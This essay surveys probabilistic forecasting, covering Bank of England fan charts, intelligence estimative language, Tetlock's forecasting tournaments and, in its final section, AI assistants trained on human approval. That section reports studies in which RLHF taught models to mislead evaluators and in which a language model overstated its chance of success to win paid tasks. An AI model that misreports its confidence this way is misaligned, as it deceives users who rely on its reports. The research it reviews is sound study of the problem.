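The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee set UK interest rates, aiming to keep inflation at 2%. Because interest rates take time to work, the committee has to act on forecasts. From 1993 the Bank published its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded area that extended above and below it by the Bank's average past error. Britton, Fisher and Whitley explain in *The Inflation Report projections* that readers concentrated on the line, which looked precise, and that many took the edges of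 the shaded area for the highest and lowest possible values. Inflation could be expected to land inside the area only a little over half the time.

The fan chart, which replaced this diagram in February 1996, is a set of coloured bands that widen into the future. The darkest band contains the single most likely outcome and has a 10% chance of containing the actual one. Each pair of lighter bands around it adds another 10%, up to 90%. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the actual outcome should fall outside the fan one time in ten.

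To draw the chart, the committee had to settle three things:

- the most likely path of inflation
- how wide the fan should be, starting from the errors of the previous ten years and adjusting for whether the future looked more or less uncertain than usual
- whether inflation was more likely to turn out above the central path or below it

The third judgment made the fan lopsided. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and gave their members windfall payments. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought they were more likely to exceed that forecast than fall short of it. If the committee gave a one in five chance to inflation being a full point higher than the most likely forecast, the average forecast would be 0.2 points above the most likely one, and the Bank would stretch the upper half of the fan to show that difference.

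Britton and colleagues wrote that the Bank wanted to avoid a degree of precision that would be "spurious". A central bank has obvious reasons to sound authoritative, but in 1996 the Bank voluntarily chose a diagram whose most prominent feature was the Bank's own uncertainty.

### Bernanke's criticisms

UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that other central banks had done about as badly, largely because nobody had foreseen the pandemic or the war in Ukraine. But he recommended abolishing the Bank's fan charts.

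Some of his objections concerned how the Bank made the fan charts. He thought past errors were a defensible starting point, but the committee then adjusted the width and slant of each fan with little or no explicit basis in data. This gave "a false sense of precision", which the charts were meant to correct. The committee also drew separate fans for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically making them consistent, although a bigger risk of high inflation ought to change the odds for the other two.

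He also thought the charts did not communicate much. Newspapers and broadcasters rarely showed them, and most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed agreed that they had little value. He wanted the Bank to publish its record of past errors, describe the risks in words, and work through scenarios, such as what would happen if energy prices stayed high.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared the fan charts with what happened and found that the probabilities were relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth. A statistical method did better than the committee in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. That seems a good reason to replace the committee's adjustments with statistics, but a weaker reason to stop publishing probabilities.

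Several economists regretted the proposal, and *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collected their replies. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, argued that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number of possible ones was even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart. Aikman pointed out that outsiders could check, as the Bank itself used to do, whether inflation had fallen inside each band of the chart as often as it should over long periods. He said it was "not at all clear" how anyone could do the same with scenarios.

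### What the Bank publishes now

The Bank committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, but it did not abolish the charts at once. In October, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (2025) that the Bank would keep the charts "for now" and base them only on past forecast errors. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words. The next month's report added detailed scenarios to the central forecast, according to the Bank's *Opening remarks November 2025* (2025).

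After war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April set out three scenarios and no central forecast. In two of them, inflation rose to a little over 3.5% by the end of the year. In the third, energy prices stayed high for a long time and inflation passed 6% in early 2027. The report's overview gave no probabilities for the scenarios.

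A reader could easily have thought that the three scenarios were equally likely. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) later explained that the first two were near the middle of the range, while the Bank's staff had based the third on energy prices at about the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by financial markets. Taylor defended the old fan chart, arguing that "the fan is still there" even when nobody draws it. If the Bank leaves the uncertainty out of its charts, people may think the forecasts are more precise than they are. Taylor suggested giving the public some guidance on how likely each scenario is.

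The Bank has become more open about its past errors. In its evaluation report, which it plans to repeat, the Bank found that energy prices accounted for about half of the 2022 error, but also that its later forecasts of wages and inflation were repeatedly too low. It judged its forecasts over the past decade to be at least as accurate as those of the average outside forecaster. The Bank did this evaluation itself, but it published the code, so others can repeat the calculation.

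### Why rain probabilities lasted longer

The fan chart was in use for a long time, and its decline is recent. But it never became part of ordinary life as the chance of rain did, and the biggest reason is probably the lack of feedback. Between the first fan chart and Bernanke's review, the Bank could test a two-year forecast over only 14 separate periods, while a weather office can test its next-day forecast 14 times in a fortnight. The Bank published a new forecast every quarter, but forecasts made close together tend to miss for the same reason, as those made before the invasion of Ukraine did.

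Even after the outcome is known, the Bank's forecasts are harder to judge than a forecast of rain, because they describe what will happen if certain assumptions hold. The Bank based its early fan charts on unchanged interest rates and later ones on the path of rates taken from financial markets. In August 2022 it also had to assume that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, although most people expected it to step in. The resulting forecast of high inflation and a long recession was probably not what the Bank's policy committee expected. Unlike a weather forecaster, the Bank also influences what it forecasts, because it changes interest rates to move inflation.

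The fan chart is harder to read than "30%", but this may matter less than it seems, since people misunderstand "30%" too and still find it useful. The Bank could have given the same information in a sentence such as "there is a one in five chance that inflation will be above 4% next year", and newspapers might well have printed it.

Households had a less obvious use for that sentence. Someone told there is a 30% chance of rain can take an umbrella, and will know by evening whether they needed it. A borrower choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage wants to know the chance that interest rates will rise, but the fan charts for inflation took interest rates as given. Investors and companies had more use for the odds of high inflation, but even in financial markets, most of the people Bernanke interviewed saw little value in the charts.

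The two cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most. But if feedback mattered most, the Bank's change of method has a drawback, because scenarios without probabilities are harder to check than a fan chart. Taylor's suggestion would help only if the Bank attached the probabilities to events that clearly do or don't happen, since inflation will never follow any scenario exactly. A stated chance that inflation will pass 6% by a given date would be easy to score, but collecting enough of these forecasts to judge the Bank would still take decades.

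## Intelligence analysts, political pundits and forecasting tournaments

The Bank of England's fan charts gave numbers that outsiders could check. Intelligence agencies and political commentators mostly forecast in words, such as "likely" or "a real danger", and hardly anyone counts how many of their forecasts came true.

### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that had worked on the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to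 the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that assigned odds to a few phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. They wanted to reserve the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases like "serious possibility".

Some colleagues liked the chart and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets' best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the words. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He gave up on getting the agencies to agree on a vocabulary. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, gave each side some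 support, since people generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a lot about other terms.

Vague wording also protects the writer. Kent thought analysts used phrases like "serious possibility" to convey something definite without taking responsibility for it. The board could say that it had warned of the attack if one came, or that it had only called an attack possible if none did. But when analysts admitted that they couldn't make an estimate, officials would ask what they were being paid for, or threaten to get the figures from people who knew less. Analysts therefore had competitors, much like the advisers in Radzevick and Moore's experiments.

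### Directive 203

The US agencies eventually adopted something close to Kent's chart. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand in 2004 that analysts express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of these terms:

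| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. An analyst with excellent sources in a divided government can have high confidence in her judgment that it has a roughly even chance of falling. Another analyst may think a missile test very likely but should have low confidence if his only evidence is one defector's word. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely". The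 rule would work better if the directive had defined the confidence levels, but the National Intelligence University reports that it did not and that agencies have used them inconsistently.

A shared vocabulary makes forecasts easier to understand, but it doesn't make them accurate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked military officers and civilian officials to judge statements about world affairs using a similar list of official terms. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The directive requires agencies to review their reports and train their analysts every year, but not to record which forecasts come true.

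### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began keeping such a count in 1984. He writes in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that by 2003 he had collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment* how Tetlock tested experts' forecasts. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well they distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. They barely beat someone who gave every outcome a one in three chance, though they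 did beat Berkeley undergraduates. Simple rules that predicted more of the same usually beat the experts. Experts forecasting within their own specialty were more confident but not much more accurate.

Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes were more accurate. They were also better at changing their minds when events surprised them. According to Collins, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as they should have, while hedgehogs moved theirs only 19%.

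Experts with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces a passage in which Tetlock reports that experts who argued in "on the one hand, on the other" terms were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). These correlations are modest, so plenty of cautious experts must have appeared on television. Tetlock thought overconfident experts both attract attention and seek it.

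*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that Tetlock promised the experts anonymity because they were wary of taking part. They therefore had no audience to impress when they answered his questions, and their overconfidence was probably sincere. If so, the media do not have to persuade anyone to exaggerate, because they can keep inviting back the people who already feel certain.

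### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found the opposite problem in a Canadian government intelligence unit. Its 15 analysts for the Middle East and Africa put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts but removed the numbers from the finished reports. Mandel and Barnes had outside experts compare 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011, with what happened.

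The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and had an average Brier penalty of 0.074. They were well calibrated, but on average they were about eight percentage points too close to 50%. This underconfidence was greater for forecasts that were harder or more important to policymakers. However, the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not just playing safe.

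The comparison with Tetlock's experts is not quite fair, since the Canadians wrote their own forecasts and may have avoided questions they couldn't answer. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too imprecise for the experts judging them to give a clear verdict. When Mandel and Barnes counted those cases as partial or uncertain outcomes, the average penalty rose only to 0.090. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good but underconfident forecasts, and no sign that easy topics were the main reason for their accuracy.

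### Blame and boldness

Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadians were cautious because they had to answer for their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials. Suppose an analyst thinks that a ceasefire has a 90% chance of holding. If she writes 75% and it holds, nobody will complain that she should have been surer. If it collapses, she can point out that she gave it a one-in-four chance of failing. Unless someone scores her forecasts, she has no reason to fear giving the lower figure. But the minister who reads her report may make a worse decision, if he would have acted on 90% but not on 75%.

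A pundit who thinks a ceasefire has a 75% chance of holding has reason to say that it will certainly hold, because certainty makes better television. Producers choose guests before anyone knows what will happen, and they rarely check the forecasts afterwards.

Fear of blame is a plausible explanation for the Canadians' caution, but nobody tested it by varying how much blame the analysts faced. A simpler explanation, given in a Policy Options article about the study, is that it is hard to be overconfident when you are usually right. But that can't easily explain why the analysts were most underconfident about the harder questions, on which people normally become more overconfident. Managers and colleagues also reviewed the forecasts, which may have made them better whether or not anyone feared blame.

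Other evidence suggests that people in national security are not cautious by nature. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, most of them military officers attending staff colleges. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. Two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. They were answering quickly, on many subjects, and no manager would read their answers. This fits the idea that accountability made the Canadians careful, although the two groups also differed in their jobs and the questions they answered. Friedman also notes that studies of American intelligence forecasts have given mixed results, so the Canadian unit may not be typical.

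Fear of blame can also make forecasts bolder. Critics fault agencies for missing an attack, and fault them again if they then warn of a threat that doesn't exist. Tetlock calls this "ping-pong" and worries that analysts will tilt their estimates to avoid repeating the latest mistake. He proposed forecasting tournaments partly to address this, because a score over many questions penalizes errors in both directions.

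### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years.

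More than 2,000 volunteers took part in the first year. They estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012, and could update their estimates until the question closed. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to about 45 minutes of training. The more effective of two courses taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams whose members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning.

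Mellers and colleagues told forecasters to aim for the lowest average Brier score. Leaderboards showed the scores of the top 10% in each group, and forecasters could also see their own. The researchers paid each forecaster $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. At the end of the first year, they put 60 of the best forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in elite teams.

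The table shows average second-year scores for forecasts made in the middle of a question's life. The project used Brier's original scale, on which a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.50.

| Group | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training and teamwork together cut the penalty by more than a quarter. The superforecasters scored 0.19. Mellers and colleagues assigned training and teams at random, so we can be fairly sure that the training and teamwork caused the improvement. But they did not choose the superforecasters at random, so it is harder to say how much the elite teams added to their members' existing ability.

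The project gained even more from combining forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit training and teamwork with improvements of about 10% each, and better statistical methods with a further 35% over a simple average. One method averaged many people's probabilities and then moved the result further from 50%. This is reasonable when each person has different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. It would be a bad idea for a single forecaster who is already overconfident.

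The project's forecasters were also well calibrated. Tetlock and colleagues say they were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. They were less reliable when they felt very sure. According to Friedman, events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. The results don't show how much the leaderboards helped, because everyone in the experiment could see a score. Tetlock believes even hedgehogs become more careful when they know somebody will soon compare their accuracy with their rivals'.

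Much shorter training can help too. Friedman showed some officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier penalty was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't seen it. These figures use the more common Brier scale, on which answering 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.25, so even the trained officials did worse than that. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

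### Important questions are often hard to score

A tournament needs questions with clear answers, because forecasters can always defend a vague prediction. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that experts whose predictions fail often say the event almost happened or will happen eventually. But the questions with clear answers may not be the ones a government cares about most. Whether Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date was easy to score, but a government may care more about whether Italy is becoming harder to govern.

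Analysts do much besides forecasting. Of the 3,881 judgments that Mandel and Barnes collected, a quarter explained events, for example by giving the likely cause of a crisis. Another 15% were conditional forecasts, such as what a country would do if its neighbour attacked, which nobody can score if the neighbour never attacks. Mandel and Barnes scored 39% of the judgments. An agency that rewarded analysts only for their scores might get less of the work that goes unscored.

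Slow outcomes are a further problem. Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas a weather forecaster gets a result every day. Waiting thirty years to grade a forecast about China's military power is impractical. Friedman suggests testing officials on facts they are unlikely to know, since these tests give results at once. The officials he studied were overconfident about both facts and the future, and rather more so about the future. Analysts can therefore learn from such a test that they are too sure of themselves, but a minister can't use it to decide whether to believe a particular long-range forecast.

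### Paying only the winner

Scoring can encourage exaggeration if only the best forecaster gets a prize, as Witkowski and colleagues showed with two competitors. The problem is worse with more competitors. Suppose 100 people forecast ten unrelated events, and all of them think each event has a 70% chance of happening. If everyone says 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the prize in a random draw. If one of them says 100% for every event instead, she wins outright whenever at least nine of the events happen, which has about a 15% chance. She is then about fifteen times as likely to win, even though her forecasts are worse, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.30 per event instead of 0.21.

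Punditry may work similarly. A commentator who alone predicted a crash can benefit from it for years, while few people remember other commentators' false predictions of crashes.

The way the Good Judgment Project paid forecasters avoided this problem, but its honours did not avoid it entirely, because only the top few forecasters earned a place on the leaderboard or in an elite team. If many of those places had gone to people who exaggerated and got lucky, their scores should have got worse the next year. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. Luck affects scores less over dozens of questions a year than over ten questions.

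### Why agencies seldom keep score

The tournament impressed many people, and Tetlock repeats a report that the project's forecasts were 30% better than those of intelligence officers with classified information. Yet few agencies seem to score their forecasts routinely. Mandel and Barnes wrote in 2014 that intelligence organisations seldom kept an objective record of their accuracy, and Friedman reported in 2025 that most national security bureaucracies still did not collect such data systematically. Every group Friedman worked with said this kind of feedback was new to them.

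Some of the reasons are practical, since analysts seldom use numbers and agencies don't routinely record outcomes. But according to Friedman, American agencies have also traditionally resisted scoring because it could expose analysts to too much criticism. That fear is reasonable, because an analyst who gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance should expect about ten not to happen, and a hostile politician could read out those ten at a hearing.

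The people who use forecasts don't always demand accuracy either. In Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock tell how the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a statistician in the wartime US Army, discovered that its month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

Agencies that don't track the accuracy of their forecasts also miss a simple way to correct them. Mandel and Barnes found that reading the Canadian analysts' 75% as 90%, and adjusting their other figures in the same way, cut the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably help less with new ones. It would also make forecasts much worse at an agency whose analysts were as overconfident as Friedman's officials, and an agency with no records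 can't know which correction it needs.

An agency that fears criticism could start as the Canadian unit did, with numerical probabilities that only analysts and their colleagues see. Analysts would then learn from their mistakes without giving critics evidence to use against the agency. But the officials who read the finished reports would still not know how often events described as "very likely" had happened.

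## AI assistants trained on human approval

Officials who read an intelligence report seldom know how often its analysts have been right, and people who ask an AI assistant for advice usually don't know its track record either. The human raters whose preferences guide RLHF have a similar problem, since they often can't check which of two answers is true. If they give lower ratings to answers that express doubt, as many clients of human experts would, the model can learn to project certainty.

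### How raters' preferences become a habit

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four sets of answers that raters had compared and that were used to train a public reward model. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected answers. So raters preferred plain statements to emphatic confidence, and liked expressions of doubt least.

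This bias was slight and may have been justified, since the answers that contained doubts may also have been worse. The reward model's bias was clearer. Zhou and colleagues asked for the capitals of various countries and had the reward model score only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", so the quality of the answer could not affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Because such scores guide training, even a small penalty for doubt can affect many answers.

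A preference for plain statements matters because readers take them as confident. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw how an AI system began its answers to obscure questions about capitals, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began with a claim of certainty and nearly 90% of those that began plainly, but only about 10% of those that began with doubt. A model can therefore project certainty just by omitting expressions of doubt, as a doctor can by telling a patient "it's migraine" without mentioning any uncertainty.

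Zhou and colleagues studied models from 2023. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later tested reward models by adding a high or a low confidence score to otherwise identical answers. One reward model preferred the high-confidence copy 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy 89 times. Its preference was nearly as strong for answers that raters had rejected. When the worse of two answers had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score, the model picked the worse answer 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither had a score. A second reward model had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

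The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one at the top of a leading ranking. All five tended to give a wrong answer a lower score if it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", even though a warning is most useful to a user when the answer is wrong. The reward models also became 22.6% less accurate, on average, at picking a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer expressed doubt.

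Both teams reduced the bias. Fein and colleagues identified a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removed it. The corrected models still favoured direct answers when they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but favoured answers that expressed doubt when they could not. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Developers who look for this bias can therefore learn from people's preferences without copying it.

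Trained assistants are overconfident too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 13.1 points. The researchers then showed the assistants possible answers to exam questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. Depending on how the researchers asked, the assistants gave an answer between 16 and 27 points more confidence when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared to come from the user.

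These six models are well behind the best assistants of late 2026, and instruction tuning includes more than human ratings, so the comparison can't show how much of the overconfidence came from raters. Benchmarks that reward guessing probably contribute too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested RLHF more directly. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. Nobody had intended this. The raters could not check everything in the time they had, so they rewarded convincing wrong answers as much as correct ones.

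### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Users could protect themselves if they learned from an assistant's mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do. University students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. After each discussion, the researchers told half of the students the correct answer.

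In the third and largest experiment, the last question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

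Students who got feedback were much less likely to follow the assistant with the bad record. Without feedback, the record made no clear difference. Students followed the assistant that had always been wrong slightly more often, but this could easily be chance.

The students were, on average, 95% sure of a correct answer, but 67% of those who had seen the assistant get everything right until then abandoned that answer when the assistant gave a different one. They had learned from feedback to rely on the assistant's record, which misled them on the one question the assistant got wrong.

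The assistant persuaded students more often on questions they were unsure about. On those questions, in the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, it persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second, where nobody got feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Students in the second experiment rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes, but they followed it just as often. They were better at rejecting false claims on questions they had felt sure about, so people who know a subject have some protection.

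People seem to start out trusting AI assistants. In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to OpenAI's GPT-5 or to another person, without being told which. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, they sided with the AI 83% of the time and with the person 50% of the time. The AI's messages were about four times as long, so its arguments may have persuaded people more than any general trust in AI did. But if trust starts high, an assistant gains little from building a good record, and only feedback can lower that trust.

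Jones and colleagues varied how accurate the assistant was, but not how confident it sounded. They told it to be as persuasive as possible in every condition, so it probably always sounded sure. The results therefore can't show whether students would have trusted the assistant less if it had hedged. The results do show that people need feedback to discover that an AI adviser is unreliable, as they did with the human advisers in Sah and colleagues' experiments. Jones and colleagues doubt that users often get this feedback. People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, and someone who follows an assistant's career advice may wait years for a result that also depends on luck and the economy.

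Zhou and colleagues varied an AI system's stated confidence in a quiz of 50 questions, with feedback after each one. When the system's confidence matched its accuracy, people soon learned when to rely on it and made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident mistakes in the first 20 questions. They made the right choice on only 86% of the later questions, although the system's confidence was reliable again by then. A third group saw five correct answers that the system had expressed doubt about, and they recovered to 98%. Each group had only about 25 people, but the results suggest that confident errors do longer-lasting damage than needless doubts. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid overconfidence when their users get quick feedback, as they might with a coding assistant whose programs either run or crash.

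### The Confidence Game

A coding assistant that works for a fee may gain from exaggerating even if the user sees every failure. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a user who decides, for each task, whether to do it herself or pay an AI agent to do it. She always succeeds when she does it herself, but it takes more effort. The agent knows its chance of success and tells her that it is high or low. It earns its fee whenever she hires it, even if it fails.

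Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to a user, her own effort costs $50, and an agent charges $10. She gains $50 by doing the task herself. If she hires an agent that succeeds with probability p, her expected gain is 100p − 10 dollars, so she should hire it only if p is above 60%. Say the agent has a 90% chance of success on easy tasks and a 30% chance on hard ones. If it reports these chances honestly, she would hire it for the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself.

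Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that it would not last if each side did what was best for itself. If the user believes every report, an agent given a hard task can say that its chance of success is high and be hired. It will probably fail, but the user will think the task was easy. Because even honest agents fail at one easy task in ten, she will put the failure down to bad luck and think no worse of the agent's honesty. An agent that cares only about fees will therefore make the same false report whenever it gets a hard task, earning $10 each time, and the user would be wrong to believe every report.

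The user might respond by suspecting agents that fail. The agent then has to weigh today's fee against the risk of losing her trust, and if it cares enough about later fees, it may exaggerate on only some of its hard tasks. It still has no incentive to be completely honest, because if it never exaggerated, she would have no reason to suspect it after a failure, and it could then exaggerate without risking her trust. Arghal and colleagues also find that agents can get away with more exaggeration when the user trusts them more, because she is more willing to blame a failure on luck.

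She also learns how well the agent performs only when she hires it. If it gives a low chance of success and she does the work herself, she never finds out whether the warning was justified. Similarly, when a patient forgoes an operation on a doctor's advice, nobody finds out how it would have gone.

The proof covers a game of two rounds, but Arghal and colleagues argue that an agent in a longer game faces the same choice between a fee now and its reputation later. However, a user with a long record could count how often "high" reports ended in failure. In the example above, an honest agent would fail at about one in ten of the tasks it called easy. An agent that had as many hard tasks as easy ones and called them all easy would fail at four in ten, and a user who kept count would soon notice the difference.

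Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent. They told it its true odds of success on each task, what the user thought of its honesty and ability, and how much its present and future fees were worth. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and almost never understated its chances. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

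In a second test, the model had to judge its chances of being right on multiple-choice maths questions. When the researchers just asked for its confidence, it was 82.2% confident on average and 72.6% accurate. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 points to 19.2. Its reports also became less informative. Outside the game, it was 28.5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but in the game it was only 13.9 points more confident. Van Zant's human advisers likewise exaggerated more when their pay depended on being chosen.

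Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew how often the model exaggerated could avoid some of this loss. But 71% of the loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even she would lose nearly half of the possible gains. If an agent reports "high" for most hard tasks as well as for the easy ones, she can discount its reports but still can't tell which tasks are hard.

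These results show how one model responded to an incentive the researchers gave it. They do not show that AI assistants generally want to be hired. A chatbot answering a tax question earns no fee, and nobody has told it that its future depends on the user's trust. The experiment is more relevant to AI agents that businesses sell by the task, because a business could create the same incentive through the agent's instructions or by training it on how often customers choose it. The business might do so without meaning to encourage exaggeration, for example by telling a sales assistant to win as much work as it can.

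### Can't judge, or doesn't say?

An overconfident model may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, or, like the surgeon who knows the failure rate, it may have that information and not report it. (A model doesn't need a motive to leave its doubts out. Training may simply have made phrases like "I'm not sure" rare in what it writes.)

Models have some information about their own accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence from the probabilities they gave to the possible answers. When asked again with the option to abstain, the models mostly abstained on the questions where their confidence had been low. In one model, the researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained less often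 when they raised it and more often when they lowered it, which is good evidence that confidence affects the decision to abstain and isn't just correlated with it.

The models also had to describe their confidence in words, on a scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". These descriptions were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that expresses its confidence only in words therefore gives users less information about its reliability than it could.

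Two earlier results also suggest that reporting is part of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' assistants became less confident in an answer when it seemed to come from the user. They had the same knowledge in both cases, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. In the first version of the Confidence Game, the researchers told the model its chances, so it did not have to estimate them. Arghal and colleagues conclude that "willingness to report, not ability to estimate" limits honesty under such incentives.

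Outside the game, however, ability matters a great deal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that a model's confidence can match how often it is right overall without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, like a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Real models do better than this, but their confidence is often similar for right and wrong answers.

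Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, and it would then answer only about four questions in ten. The researchers think developers are often unwilling to accept this loss, and so release models that answer nearly everything.

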